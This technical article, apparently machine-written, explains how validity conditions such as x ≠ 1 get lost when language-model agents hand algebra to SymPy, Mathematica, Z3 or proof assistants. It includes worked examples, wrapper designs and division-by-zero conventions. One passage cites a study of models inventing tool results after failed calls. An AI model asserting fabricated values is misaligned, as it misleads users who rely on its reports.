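# Dropped validity conditions when language model agents delegate work to symbolic tools

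## What a validity condition is and where delegation can lose it

Language models make mistakes in exact calculation, so developers often connect them to programs that calculate reliably, such as a calculator, an equation solver or a Python interpreter. The model sends the calculation to the program and bases its answer on the result. But many results hold only under some condition. A formula may fail when one of its variables is zero, and a statistical estimate may mislead when the measurements depend on one another. If the condition is lost between the user's question and the final answer, the user gets a result that looks complete but may be wrong for their case.

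A *validity condition* is a statement that must be true for a result to hold, such as "x is not 1". Mathematicians and statisticians have always had to keep track of these conditions. Delegating work to a symbolic tool adds several handovers where a condition can be lost.

### Agents, tools and encodings

*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as an interface to a program that runs outside the language model, where the model writes the call and its inputs. This includes search engines and weather services. A *symbolic tool*, more narrowly, is a program that calculates or reasons by fixed rules. Examples are calculators; computer algebra systems, which manipulate formulas exactly; SMT solvers such as Z3, which decide whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all be true together; and code interpreters, which run a program the model has written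 and return its output. The computer algebra system that matters most below is SymPy, a free Python library.

In a tool call, the model receives the user's question and descriptions of the available tools, then writes text that names a tool and supplies its inputs. A server runs the tool and adds the result to the model's working text, and the model continues writing from there. The tool receives only the inputs that the model wrote, and the model gets back only what the tool's interface returns.

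An *agent* is a language model that calls tools and uses their output to complete a task, which is close to the usage in *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026). Wang and colleagues note a stricter textbook definition that arguably excludes a model with only a calculator, because it neither perceives its surroundings nor acts on them. The looser definition is more useful for discussing delegated calculation.

The *encoding* is the formula, constraint model or program that the agent writes to represent the user's problem. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) describes how the model translates the problem and the solver then searches for an answer, with guarantees that the model's own reasoning lacks. Those guarantees apply to the encoding, so if it leaves out something the user specified, the solver can return a correct answer to a different problem.

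### What the conditions look like

Some validity conditions restrict the domain, the set of values a variable may take. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) includes the equation log2(x - 1) + log2(x - 5) = 3, which reduces to a quadratic with the roots 3 + 2√3 and 3 - 2√3, roughly 6.46 and -0.46. Real logarithms are defined only for positive inputs, so x must exceed 5, and only the larger root solves the original equation.

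Other validity conditions require a nonzero denominator. The equation ax + b = cx + d has the solution x = (d - b)/(a - c) if a and c differ. If they are equal, the formula divides by zero, and the equation has either no solution or infinitely many. A value at which an otherwise correct formula fails is called an *exceptional case*. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), a test of how well models verify mathematical steps, generates equations of this form and rules out a = c in advance so that each has a single solution.

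Integer and sign restrictions usually come from what a variable stands for. The equation x^2 = 1 has the solutions -1 and 1, but only 1 can be the length of a fence. SymPy's *Solvers* documentation page uses the same equation and shows that declaring the variable positive leaves only 1. Likewise, a calculation may return 4.3 buses when the user can only hire whole ones.

Assumptions about data are harder to spot because they appear nowhere in the formula. The usual standard error of an average is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation and n is the number of observations, and it assumes the observations are independent. Suppose a file holds fifty blood-pressure readings, five from each of ten patients. A program will set n to 50, and the resulting standard error will probably make the average look more precise than it is. Whether the readings are independent depends on how someone collected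 them, which may not be clear from the column of numbers alone.

An agent can deal with a validity condition in two ways. It can *discharge* the condition by showing that it holds in the given case. For example, if the condition is that a and c differ, and a is 3 and c is 1, the answer need not mention the condition. If a and c remain symbols, the agent should give a *conditional answer*, which states the conditions under which it holds.

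### One equation, two routes

Suppose a user asks an agent to solve

(x^2 - 1)/(x - 1) = 2.

The numerator factors into (x - 1)(x + 1). Cancelling x - 1 leaves x + 1 = 2, so x = 1. But putting x = 1 into the original fraction gives 0/0, which is undefined, so the equation has no solution.

The cancellation is valid as long as its condition is kept. The fraction equals x + 1 *for every x other than 1*, so the problem becomes "x + 1 = 2 and x is not 1", which has no solution. Dropping the condition introduces x = 1 as an *extraneous solution*, a value that solves the transformed equation but not the original one. This comes up in ordinary school algebra. In Illustrative Mathematics' *An Extraneous Solution*, pupils explain why clearing denominators in a similar equation also produces an impossible x = 1.

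*Beyond the Answer Key* defines a step from one equation to the next as strictly equivalent if both have the same solutions, and as candidate-generating if it keeps every true solution but may add others. Candidate-generating steps are acceptable only if the solver later checks each candidate against the original equation and rejects those that fail. Here the original equation has no solutions and x + 1 = 2 has the solution x = 1, so the cancellation is candidate-generating and the solver must check x = 1 against the original.

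In SymPy the two routes look like this:

```
>>> simplify((x**2 - 1)/(x - 1))
x + 1
>>> solve(Eq(x + 1, 2), x)
[1]

>>> solve(Eq((x**2 - 1)/(x - 1), 2), x)
[]
```

The first route simplifies the equation and then solves it. The second passes the original equation straight to `solve`, which correctly returns an empty list. The results differ because SymPy, by default, tests candidate solutions and excludes any that make a denominator zero. The same test runs on the first route, but x + 1 = 2 has no denominator to check.

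A caller can disable the test with the option `check=False`. SymPy's *Solving Guidance* presents this as a way to save time, at the risk of invalid solutions. In its example, sin(x)/x = 0, the default call returns only π, while the unchecked call also returns 0. The default check can also reject a solution that the caller may consider valid. SymPy documents an equation with a cube root for which the checked call finds nothing and the unchecked call finds 1/3. That value solves the equation if the cube root of a negative number is negative, as taught in school, but SymPy uses a complex root instead, so the result of the check depends on the convention for roots.

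### Four places where the condition can go missing

The agent can lose a condition during **encoding**, either by doing the cancellation itself and sending SymPy only x + 1 = 2, or by leaving out a restriction that the user put in words. SymPy's *Solve an Equation Algebraically* explains that solutions are complex by default, so x^4 = 256 yields four roots, or two if the caller declares x to be real. Some interfaces give the agent no way to declare this. The SymPy toolkit that Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built for an agent in *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces* has an equation-solving tool that accepts only an equation and a variable name. An agent using it would have to remember that x is real and filter the roots afterwards. The prompt in *SymCode* (2025) instead has the model write a whole SymPy program, declare its symbols positive or integer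 where appropriate, and substitute solutions back into the original equations.

The tool's own calculation can lose the condition even when the agent sends the original fraction faithfully, because the agent asked for a simplification. In *Rational function factor cancellation in simplify*, EKW (2017) complained on SymPy's mailing list about a factor being cancelled in this way. The developer Aaron Meurer replied that the behaviour was deliberate, since most users would find the alternative annoying. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) shows that the condition can be lost within a single call, with an example in which a computer algebra system wrongly returns x = 1 for an equation because it simplified a fraction before solving.

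Whether a validity condition is lost can also depend on how the input is written. Moving the 2 to the left-hand side of the running example gives (x^2 - 2x + 1)/(x - 1) = 0, whose numerator factors as (x - 1)^2. *Automatic simplification leads to wrong results in domain determination* (Saraogi, 2016) reported that SymPy leaves this fraction unchanged when the numerator is expanded but automatically simplifies (x - 1)^2/(x - 1) to x - 1 on input. An agent that writes the factored version therefore gets the invalid solution x = 1 from `solve`, even with its default check on, because SymPy cancels the denominator before `solve` runs.

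**The model's reading of the output.** Some tools report conditions, but not always where a program or a model looks for the answer. In the forum thread *Solve equation in Symbolics.jl*, a computer algebra package for the Julia language returns the roots y and -2y, and prints "Assuming (y^2) != 0" on separate lines above them. The assumption never reaches the model if the software connecting it to the tool forwards only the returned list, and the model can miss it even if the software forwards everything. In the toolkit of Huang and colleagues, a successful simplification returns a status of "success" and a result, with no field for conditions, so the model would have to work out for itself that x + 1 came from a fraction.

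An agent can state a condition in its working, then omit or contradict it in the **final answer**. For example, a user might ask for a simpler version of (x^2 - 1)/(x - 1) for a spreadsheet, and the agent might note that x cannot be 1 but reply only "x + 1". Output formats can make this omission more likely. The prompt in *SymCode* asks for careful domain checks and then for a program that prints only the final answer, so a condition recorded in the program's comments is not printed. Huang and colleagues describe a contradiction by GPT-4o-mini, which correctly wrote that an angle lay between 3π/4 and π, then chose 5π/4.

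All four losses can lead to the same wrong answer, so someone has to read the record of the calls to tell which one occurred.

### How a lost condition differs from other failures

Unlike an arithmetic slip, a lost condition can occur even when every step of the algebra is correct. In the logarithm example from *Learning What to Practice*, a model derived the same two correct roots of the quadratic in two attempts, but enforced x > 5 in only one. The recorded cause was a failure to check candidates against the original domain, which rechecking the algebra would not have revealed.

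A failed call is one that the tool never properly carries out. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) lists the usual causes: the tool is unreachable, the model picks the wrong tool, or the call is malformed or contains inputs the tool rejects. Its main subject is invented tool results, where a well-formed call returns nothing usable and the model asserts a value anyway. By contrast, when `solve` returns 1 for x + 1 = 2, the call succeeded and the result is real.

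Existing classifications of tool errors therefore tend to miss lost conditions. *ToolFailBench* (2026) has separate labels for skipping a required tool, ignoring its result and adding invented data to it. It counts a response as correct if the model calls the expected tool and uses the returned data, so the answer x = 1 could count as correct. A taxonomy summarised in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) comes closer, with categories for errors in specifying inputs and in interpreting outputs, but the input errors it describes are missing or made-up parameters. Huang and colleagues sorted 68 wrong answers into ten types, none specific to conditions, and classed the misplaced angle as a reasoning mistake.

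A lost condition often produces a *silent failure*, a run that ends without an error message but answers the wrong problem or gives a wrong result. The tool reports an error only when it cannot process its input, and it can process x + 1 = 2. Unless someone adds a separate check, nothing in the run compares that input with the user's original equation. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026), which studied combinatorial problems, traced essentially all wrong solutions under its baseline prompt to the encoding rather than to the solver.

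### When the loss matters

Many lost conditions do no harm. If the user had asked when (x^2 - 1)/(x - 1) equals 5, dropping the condition x ≠ 1 would still give x = 4, which is correct. The loss matters when the exceptional case lies within the range the user cares about, or when a later step relies on the missing condition.

The expression that EKW posted shows that a dropped condition can be harmless in one use and cause an error in another. SymPy simplified (x^2 + x)/((x - 1)(x + 1)) to x/(x - 1), which is valid except at x = -1. The exception doesn't affect a plot of the function from 2 to 10. But if an agent sets the simplified form equal to 1/2 a few steps later, the only solution is x = -1, where the original is undefined. Sarma and Hay warn that early errors in computer algebra can carry through to nonsensical results, and a long agent run has many later steps where this can happen.

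Where the denominator came from also matters. Meurer pointed out in the same thread that people often create such gaps by accident when they multiply and divide by the same term, and in that case the user may want the gap filled. In the running example, one natural reading of (x^2 - 1)/(x - 1) is the slope of the line through the points on the curve y = x^2 at 1 and x. If the user wants a second point that makes the slope 2, there is none, but if the user wants the tangent, which is the line approached as the two points merge, then x = 1 is the right answer. SymPy receives the same fraction in both cases, so the agent has to work out from the user's request which one the user means.

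## How computer algebra systems handle exceptional cases

Most computer algebra systems return *generic* results, which hold for almost all values of the variables, and they often leave the exceptions unstated. SymPy does this when it cancels x - 1 from (x^2 - 1)/(x - 1). A mathematician who knows the convention can look for the exceptions, and an agent has to do the same, often with only a line of text to work from.

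### Two meanings of a symbol

Whether x/x equals 1 depends on what x is. Algebraists often treat x as a *formal indeterminate*, a symbol that doesn't stand for any number. Expressions in x then follow fixed rules for adding, multiplying and dividing. The symbol x is a different object from 0, so x/x is 1 with no exceptions. But if x stands for an unknown number, x/x = 1 holds only if that number is not 0.

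Some systems use the same variables for indeterminates and for numbers. Johansson (2020), in *FunGrim*, a paper on a library of mathematical formulas, calls this ambiguity a frequent source of bugs. The system cancels common factors as if x were an indeterminate, and the user then reads x as a number.

Like SymPy's developer Meurer, Stoutemyer (2012), in *Simplifying products of fractional powers of powers*, defends cancelling anyway, because results would otherwise become unacceptably complicated and the gap is often an artefact. It may come from an earlier step in the system's own calculation, or from a choice such as polar coordinates, while the physical quantity is probably continuous there. One of Stoutemyer's examples is

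1/(c(cx - 1)) + 1/c.

Both terms are undefined at c = 0, but their sum simplifies to x/(cx - 1), which equals -x there. The original expression approaches the same value as c approaches 0, so the simplified form is arguably an improvement. However, Stoutemyer acknowledges that substituting a number before simplifying may give a different answer from substituting it afterwards.

### The specialization problem

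Putting particular values into a general formula is called *specialization*. Corless, Jeffrey and Stoutemyer (2020), in *Integrals of functions containing parameters*, use the name *specialization problem* for the trouble this can cause, including formulas that become invalid. Their simplest example is the integral of a power of x. Leaving out the constant of integration, the usual formula is

∫ x^n dx = x^(n+1)/(n+1).

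The general formula for the integral of x^n, x^(n+1)/(n+1), fails at n = -1 because it divides by zero. The integral of 1/x still exists, and for positive x it is ln x. In Maple, a caller who sets n = -1 before integrating gets ln x, while a caller who integrates first and then sets n = -1 gets a division-by-zero error.

Corless and colleagues call the usual formula for the integral of x^n, x^(n+1)/(n+1), a *generic* result. A *comprehensive* result also gives a separate formula for each special case, which here is ln x when n = -1.

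The generic formula fails because of the constant that everyone leaves out. Write ε for n + 1, so that ε is close to 0 when n is close to -1. Then

x^ε/ε = e^(ε ln x)/ε = 1/ε + ln x + (terms that vanish as ε goes to 0).

The 1/ε term grows without limit, but it doesn't depend on x. It is therefore a constant of integration, and subtracting it leaves an equally correct integral:

(x^(n+1) - 1)/(n+1).

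The usual antiderivative of x^n, x^(n+1)/(n+1), is undefined at n = -1. Subtracting the constant 1/(n+1) gives (x^(n+1) - 1)/(n+1), which tends to ln x as n approaches -1. At x = 2 and n = -0.999, the usual formula gives about 1000.69 and the adjusted one gives about 0.6934, while ln 2 is about 0.6931. Corless and colleagues credit the idea to William Kahan and show how to find such constants for other integrals.

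Substituting n = -1 directly into the adjusted formula still gives 0/0, so the program has to take a limit instead. Close to n = -1, the numerator subtracts two nearly equal numbers, which loses precision. Users may not want the adjustment either. When one of the three authors built the adjusted formula into an early computer algebra program, many mathematics teachers immediately complained that it was wrong, although it differed from the textbook answer only by a constant.

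It would be easy to dismiss n = -1 as a curiosity, but sometimes the exceptional case is the one the user cares about most. Consider a frictionless oscillator with natural frequency k, pushed at frequency ω:

x'' + k^2 x = cos(ωt).

Corless and colleagues report that Mathematica and Maple both return a solution containing the term cos(ωt)/(k^2 - ω^2) without stating that it fails when ω equals k. This case is resonance, where the driving frequency matches the natural frequency and the oscillation keeps growing. To get the correct term, t sin(kt)/(2k), the user must set ω = k and solve again. If an engineer asks an agent how a structure responds to vibration and the agent passes on only the general formula, the answer omits the dangerous case of resonance.

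### Zeros that the system does not recognise

In the examples so far, anyone can see from the formula where the denominator becomes zero. A system can also fail to notice that a denominator is zero everywhere. Stoutemyer gives this example:

(z - z) / ( √(w^2)/w^3 - 1/(w√(w^2)) ).

The numerator is 0. Putting the two terms of the denominator over w^3 √(w^2) gives w^2 - w^2 on top, so the denominator is 0 as well. The expression is therefore 0/0, which is undefined, but Stoutemyer found that most systems returned 0.

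The error comes from *default simplification*, the changes a system makes automatically whenever someone enters an expression. It reduced the numerator to 0 but didn't reduce the denominator. Most systems also have a rule that 0 divided by anything is 0 unless they recognise the divisor as zero or undefined, and that rule replaced the whole expression with 0. Running a more powerful simplification command afterwards doesn't help, because it receives only the 0.

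Stoutemyer tested five systems, including Maple 15 and Mathematica 8, on 86 related expressions. About 11% of the results differed from the input at some point where the input had a value, and in 50% the system failed to recognise zero.

Computer algebra systems can also miss a zero denominator when an expression contains only numbers. In *Representation, simplification and display of fractional powers of rational numbers*, Rich and Stoutemyer (2018) wrote (28/15)^(2/3), roughly 1.516, in sixteen equivalent ways, then divided 0 by the difference between pairs of these forms. Every denominator equalled 0, so the correct result was always 0/0. Default simplification recognised only 17% of the zero denominators in Maple and 18% in Maxima, a free computer algebra system. Maple's `simplify` command could recognise all of them, but it still returned 0 for the other 83% because default simplification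 ran first. Mathematica recognised every one, apparently because it converts such numbers to a single standard form.

These counts come from versions of Maple and Maxima that are about fifteen years old, tested on expressions chosen to be difficult, so they are weak evidence of how often current systems fail. But the order of steps still matters for agents. SymPy automatically cancels (x - 1)^2/(x - 1) before `solve` runs, which is the same kind of loss, and no later call can recover the missing denominator from the result.

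### Declaring what a variable is

A caller can prevent some errors by telling the system what values a variable can take. The square root of x^2 shows why this matters. For real numbers the root sign means the non-negative root, so √(x^2) is 3 both when x is 3 and when x is -3. Replacing √(x^2) with x is correct in the first case and wrong in the second. SymPy and Mathematica can therefore give different results depending on what the caller has declared:

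| Declared about x | Result for √(x^2) |
|---|---|
| nothing, so x may be complex | √(x^2), unchanged |
| x is real | the absolute value of x |
| x is positive | x |
| x is negative | -x |

SymPy's *Assumptions* guide explains that SymPy leaves √(x^2) alone by default because replacing it with x would not be valid for every possible x. Elsewhere, the SymPy documentation gives a general rule that functions never perform an operation unless it is true for all values that the assumptions allow. SymPy still cancels x/x, which strictly speaking breaks that rule, but only at x = 0, whereas replacing √(x^2) with x would be wrong for every negative number. An agent that has seen SymPy leave √(x^2) alone should not expect it to apply the rule as strictly everywhere.

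Declarations can also introduce a condition that the user never gave. The SymPy guide recommends setting as many assumptions as possible so that expressions simplify further, which is sensible for someone who knows the assumptions are true. But if an agent declares x positive just to get a tidier answer, SymPy simplifies `sqrt(x**2)` to `x` even though the user never said x was positive. SymPy stores the assumption with the symbol but doesn't print it, so the condition is lost when the result is converted to text.

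Some functions ignore declared assumptions. The guide describes `solve` as unusual among SymPy's high-level functions because it checks the assumptions on the unknowns and adjusts its output to match.

### Results that carry their conditions

Systems can also put conditions in the result itself. One way is a *piecewise* result, which lists several formulas along with the condition for each. SymPy does this for the integral of x^n:

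```
>>> integrate(x**n, x)
Piecewise((x**(n + 1)/(n + 1), Ne(n, -1)), (log(x), True))
```

`Ne(n, -1)` means that n is not equal to -1, and `True` marks the formula for all remaining cases. If the caller later sets n = -1, SymPy returns log(x), so substituting late no longer causes a failure.

Other SymPy functions return the condition as a separate item. SymPy's *Symbolic Integrals* shows this for the Mellin transform, an integral that turns a function of x into a function of a new variable s. For e^(-x), SymPy returns the answer gamma(s), the range of s in which it is valid, and any further condition. Separate conditions are easy to drop, as in the SymPy documentation's example of solving a differential equation with a related transform, where the caller sets `noconds=True` to get only the formula and use it directly in the next step.

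Mathematica has an option called `GenerateConditions`. According to Wolfram's *GenerateConditions* (1996), a page in the documentation by Mathematica's developer, its possible settings are:

| Setting | What the function returns |
|---|---|
| `True` | any condition that the result needs |
| `False` | the result without its conditions |
| `Automatic` | a condition only if it is not generically satisfied |
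| `All` | all possible answers, as a piecewise result |
| `None` | the problem unevaluated, if the answer needs conditions |

Whether a function gives conditions by default depends on the function. In one example on the same page, `Integrate` gives conditions for a definite integral without being asked, while in another, `FourierTransform` omits them unless the caller asks. For indefinite integrals, Wolfram promises only to look for results that are correct for almost all parameter values.

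A "generic" result can also fail at more than a few isolated values. Wolfram's *When do I use GenerateConditions and Assumptions with Integrate or Sum?* discusses the infinite sum 1 + x + x^2 + x^3 + ..., for which Mathematica returns 1/(1 - x) by default. This formula holds only if the absolute value of x is below 1, which rules out most of the number line. At x = 2, for example, it gives -1, although the sum 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + ... grows without limit. With `GenerateConditions` set to `True`, Mathematica attaches the condition to the answer.

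The caller can instead specify in advance that x lies between -1 and 1. Mathematica then again returns 1/(1 - x) without the condition, and Wolfram warns that callers will need to remember the condition when they use the result. So an agent can encode the user's restriction correctly and still receive an answer that doesn't mention it.

FunGrim is much stricter than either system. Johansson shows that its software leaves x/x unchanged, even when the caller declares that x is a complex number, and returns 1 only after the caller adds that x is not 0. The library also records the assumptions for its formulas. For example, Fungrim (2019), the project's website, stores the identity √(x^2) = |x| with a separate field for the assumption that x is real.

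Johansson is this strict because generic rules can contradict one another. The example is a "proof" in Mathematica that e = 2, using the function 1F1(a, b, z). One rule says that if a and b are equal, the function is e^z. Another says that if a is -1, it is 1 - z/b. Each rule is fine for most values, but they disagree when z = 1 and a = b = -1. A caller who first makes a and b equal gets e, and a caller who first sets a = -1 gets 1 + 1 = 2. Johansson notes that SymPy has the same problem.

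A stored condition can still be wrong. When Johansson first tested FunGrim's formulas automatically, by substituting values that satisfied their stated assumptions, he found errors in 24 of the 2,618 entries. In six of those, the assumptions were wrong.

### The cost of tracking every case

If keeping conditions is possible, why don't systems always do it? One reason is size. A calculation with ten quantities that may or may not be zero could have up to 2^10, or 1,024, combinations to consider. Even a single integral can get out of hand. Corless and colleagues begin with

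∫ (α^(σz) - α^(λz))^2 dz,

for which Maple and Mathematica return a formula of three terms. It fails if α is 0 or 1, if λ or σ is 0, if λ = -σ, and for combinations of these. Setting σ = 0, for instance, leaves a perfectly ordinary function to integrate but puts a zero under one of the terms. The comprehensive version needs a long list of formulas with a set of conditions for each. Designers are reluctant to return such results by default, Corless and colleagues explain, because the calculations can quickly become unmanageable and many users would find the output too much.

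Checking conditions also takes time. SymPy can tell that (x - 2)^2 + 1 is positive for every real x. After expanding the same expression to x^2 - 4x + 5, it answers `None`, meaning that it doesn't know. The guide says this is deliberate, since SymPy consults its assumptions constantly during low-level calculations and more thorough checks would slow everything down. Rich and Stoutemyer describe a similar trade-off for roots of numbers. The method taught in school requires factoring whole numbers, which can take unacceptably long when the numbers are large. Even Mathematica's default simplification did not recognise that

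√(12345701^2 · 12345709) - 12345701 √12345709

is zero, though its slower `FullSimplify` command did.

Extra computing time can't solve the problem completely. Stoutemyer notes that it is provably impossible to guarantee that a system will recognise every expression equal to zero, even within some rather simple classes. Therefore, no system can be guaranteed to find every exceptional case.

A more modest goal is to record the exceptional cases that a system does detect. Stoutemyer proposes that systems should optionally attach a proviso such as "w ≠ 0" to any result in which they have cancelled something. This should take much less computation than a comprehensive result, because the system only has to record what it has just divided out, without working out what happens at the exception.

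### What the wrapper passes on

Even if the computer algebra system keeps a condition, it may not reach the model. Many agents use the system through a *wrapper*, a small program that turns the model's tool call into a command and the output into text. The SymPy toolkit of Huang and colleagues is a useful example because its full code is public. It offers 26 tools for tasks such as simplifying, solving and integrating. Its developers preferred these tools to having the model write Python because the model doesn't need to produce correct code and the wrapper can handle errors.

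When the model asks the toolkit to simplify (x^2 - 1)/(x - 1), it gets back only x + 1 and the status "success", which means that Python finished without raising an error. The request is just as bare. It contains the expression as text, and SymPy's parser creates the symbol x with no assumptions attached. Several pieces of information have no place in this exchange:

| Information | In SymPy | In the toolkit |
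|---|---|---|
| x is real, positive or an integer | the caller declares it when creating the symbol | no input field |
| a factor cancelled during simplification | SymPy does not record it | no output field |
| whether `solve` should test its candidates | the caller can set `check` | no input field, so always the default |
| separate formulas for special cases | a piecewise result | no separate field, but they appear in the result text |

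The last row shows that text output can preserve conditions. When the model calls the tool to integrate x^n, the wrapper converts SymPy's whole piecewise answer to text, including the requirement that n is not -1. The missing conditions are those that SymPy has already discarded or that the model had no way to send.

One of the tools, `check_continuity`, could help find a missing exception. It takes an expression, a variable and a point, and compares the expression's value at that point with the limits on either side. For the original fraction at x = 1, both limits are 2 and the value is undefined, so the tool should return "False". But the model has to choose x = 1 as the point to check and submit the original fraction. If it submits the simplified x + 1, the tool returns "True".

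An input field for assumptions is easy to get wrong because SymPy treats two symbols with the same name as different if their assumptions differ. Suppose a developer changes the toolkit's differentiation tool to declare the variable positive, but doesn't change the parser. The expression x^2 then contains an ordinary x, and the tool differentiates with respect to a positive x that doesn't appear in the expression. It returns 0 with no error message. The SymPy guide shows how to avoid this by giving the parser the declared symbol, so that the expression and the command use the same x.

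An agent that writes its own SymPy program, as in *SymCode*, avoids the fixed fields, but the program contains the declarations and checks only if the model writes them.

### A reliable check on a simplified problem

Wrappers can do mathematics as well as pass messages, and any mathematics they do has its own validity conditions. *O-Forge* (Khaitan and Ganesh, 2025) describes a tool that combines a language model with Mathematica to prove asymptotic inequalities, which state that one quantity is at most some constant C times another across a whole range of values.

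The model suggests how to divide the range. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to show that xy is at most a constant times x log x + e^y, for x at least 1 and y at least 0. A useful place to split the range is y = 2 log x. If y is at most 2 log x, then xy is at most 2x log x. If y is greater, then x is less than e^(y/2), so xy is less than y e^(y/2), which is less than e^y. Mathematica's `Resolve` function then checks each piece and returns `True` only if it has proved the statement it received.

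For infinite sums, O-Forge adds a step between the model's suggestion and the check. `Resolve` handles the full expressions poorly, so the program replaces the numerator and denominator of each term in the sum with their largest parts. Khaitan and Ganesh first tried language models for this, but the models found the right simplification only sporadically, so Mathematica code now does it. The replacement is safe if the denominator is a sum of positive terms, because dropping terms can only make the denominator smaller and the fraction larger. It may fail if the denominator has a negative term. For example, replacing d^2 - 100 with d^2 hides the fact that 1/(d^2 - 100) is undefined at d = 10. The program is meant to guard against this by dividing the range further around such points.

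Khaitan and Ganesh nevertheless acknowledge that the simplification may not be valid for more complex sums. If it is not, `Resolve` can correctly prove a statement about the wrong sum. `Resolve` also doesn't produce a proof that another program could check, so a user has to trust Mathematica's closed-source code. When every piece returns `True`, O-Forge prints "Proof verified", with no mention that the proof depends on the simplification being valid.

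## What logic solvers and proof assistants do with division by zero

An agent can send (x^2 - 1)/(x - 1) = 2 to a logic solver exactly as the user wrote it, and the solver can still wrongly return x = 1. A computer algebra system usually returns that answer because the denominator was cancelled, but a logic solver can return it with the denominator still in place, because many of these tools give 0/0 a value.

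The same is true of *proof assistants* such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. These are programs in which people or models write theorems and proofs in a formal language, and a small core program called the *kernel* checks every step.

### Why 1/0 needs a value

Most of these tools use a logic in which a function must return a value for every input. Division takes two real numbers, and 0 is a real number, so 1/0 must have a value. A program can stop with an error instead, but a formula in ordinary logic must be either true or false.

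Brown (2024), in *Semantics of Division for Polynomial Solvers*, shows that treating every equation or inequality with a zero denominator as false doesn't work as a rule of logic, although mathematicians do roughly this when they reject x = 1 in the running example. The claim "1/x^2 is negative for some x" is false, so its negation, "1/x^2 is at least 0 for every x", should be true. But the rule makes the negation false as well, because the inequality has a zero denominator at x = 0. The rule also makes 1/x = 1/x false at x = 0.

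### Two conventions

One solution is to fix the value, usually by setting x/0 = 0. Brown lists Isabelle and the theorem prover ACL2 as examples. Lean also follows this rule. In Lean's current documentation, *Init.Data.Nat.Div.Basic* gives a formula for dividing natural numbers that returns 0 when the divisor is 0. For real numbers, the rule comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Mathlib's *Groups with an adjoined zero element* sets the inverse of 0 to 0, and dividing by a number means multiplying by its inverse. Rocq's *Library Coq.Reals.RIneq* calls the same rule a "convenient choice".

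The other solution is to leave the value open, as SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, does for real numbers. Division must give the ordinary result whenever the divisor is not 0, but t/0 can be any number, and that number can vary with t. For example, 1/0 could be 7 while 2/0 is -3.

This is still the rule in the current version, 2.7. The main changes since version 2.6 are a form of polymorphism and a theory of maps, neither of which affects division (SMT-LIB, 2026). *Reals_Ints* (Tinelli, 2010), a definition file updated for version 2.7, still declares division for every pair of real numbers. Microsoft's Z3 guide, *Arithmetic*, confirms that the solver allows division by zero and leaves the result unspecified.

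Fixed-length binary integers are an exception. As smt.st's *Division by 0* explains, SMT solvers give x/0 the value whose bits are all 1, which for an unsigned 8-bit number is 255. An agent that changes the type of its variables can therefore change how the solver treats division by zero.

### One equation under each convention

Take the running example again:

(x^2 - 1)/(x - 1) = 2.

The only candidate is x = 1, which makes the left side 0/0, so the equation has no solution in ordinary mathematics. It also has no solution if division by zero returns 0, because it becomes 0 = 2. But under SMT-LIB, 0/0 can be 2, so the equation is satisfiable, and x = 1 is its only solution.

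The zero convention gives the ordinary answer here, but it doesn't always. The last two rows of this table are Brown's examples:

| Constraint | Ordinary mathematics | x/0 = 0 | SMT-LIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x^2 - 1)/(x - 1) = 2 | no solution | no solution | x = 1, if 0/0 is 2 |
| 3/x^2 + 2 = 0 | no solution | no solution | x = 0, if 3/0 is -2 |
| (x^2 + 1)/x^2 ≤ 1 | no solution | x = 0 | x = 0, if 1/0 is at most 1 |

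Some solvers return answers that depend on giving division by zero a value. Staple asked on a programming forum whether x = 0 and y = 1/x can both hold, and found that the SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 treat the pair as satisfiable, meaning that both can hold, while Mathematica finds no solution. In a reply to Simd's question *what does this output from z3 mean*, another user asked Z3 for a whole number a with a > 2 and a/0 = 5. Z3 printed `sat`, for satisfiable, and `[a = 3]`. The output doesn't show that the answer depends on 3/0 being 5, so an agent that reads it sees an ordinary solution.

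The solver could report the value it used for a division by zero. SMT-COMP, the annual competition for SMT solvers, has a 2026 track that checks solutions and requires this value if the answer depends on it. For the constraint 1/x = 0.5, a solver that returns x = 2 can omit the value, but one that returns x = 0 must include that 1/0 is 0.5.

An agent can also avoid the problem in its encoding. Microsoft suggests putting each division inside an if-then-else expression that sets the value for a zero divisor. For the running example, it is simpler to add the constraint that x - 1 is not 0, which correctly makes the problem unsatisfiable.

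### Brown's case against both conventions

Brown is concerned with solvers for polynomial constraints, including those in Mathematica and Maple. These solvers have to remove any division before they can start. Under x/0 = 0, that means splitting each constraint with a denominator D into two cases:

- If D is not 0, multiply both sides by D^2. This is positive, so an inequality keeps its direction.
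- If D is 0, replace the fraction with 0.

For (x^2 + 1)/x^2 ≤ 1, the case where x is not 0 simplifies to x^2 ≤ 0, which is impossible. If division by zero is defined as 0, the case where x = 0 gives 0 ≤ 1, which is true, so x = 0 becomes a solution.

The second case exists only because of the convention, and in larger problems it can add a polynomial that has nothing to do with the user's question. One of Brown's examples combines z^2 - 3x + 2y^2 = 1 with

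8y + 8y/x^2 ≤ 8 - (z + y + 1)^2.

Setting x = 0 and replacing the fraction with 0 leaves 8y ≤ 8 - (z + y + 1)^2. When the solver eliminates x to find which y and z are possible, the answer includes part of the ellipse z^2 + 2y^2 = 1, which ordinary mathematics would exclude. The solver also has to carry the extra polynomial through the rest of a calculation that is often already slow.

Leaving the value open causes a more basic problem. Since t/0 can differ for each t, the terms 1/0, 2/0 and 3/0 behave like three extra unknowns. Formulas that contain "for every x" can go further, as Jovanović (2026), in *Nonlinear Arithmetic with SMTLIB Division is Undecidable*, shows in a short proof. Suppose a formula requires that

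- x/0 = 0 for every x from 0 up to but not including 1, and
- (x + 1)/0 = x/0 + 1 for every x.

If x/0 must equal x rounded down to a whole number, the constraint a/0 = a forces a to be a whole number. A problem about real numbers can then express any polynomial equation in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide which of those equations have solutions. Without division by variable quantities, an algorithm can decide every polynomial problem over the real numbers. Jovanović notes that most standard test problems divide only by constants, so they are unaffected.

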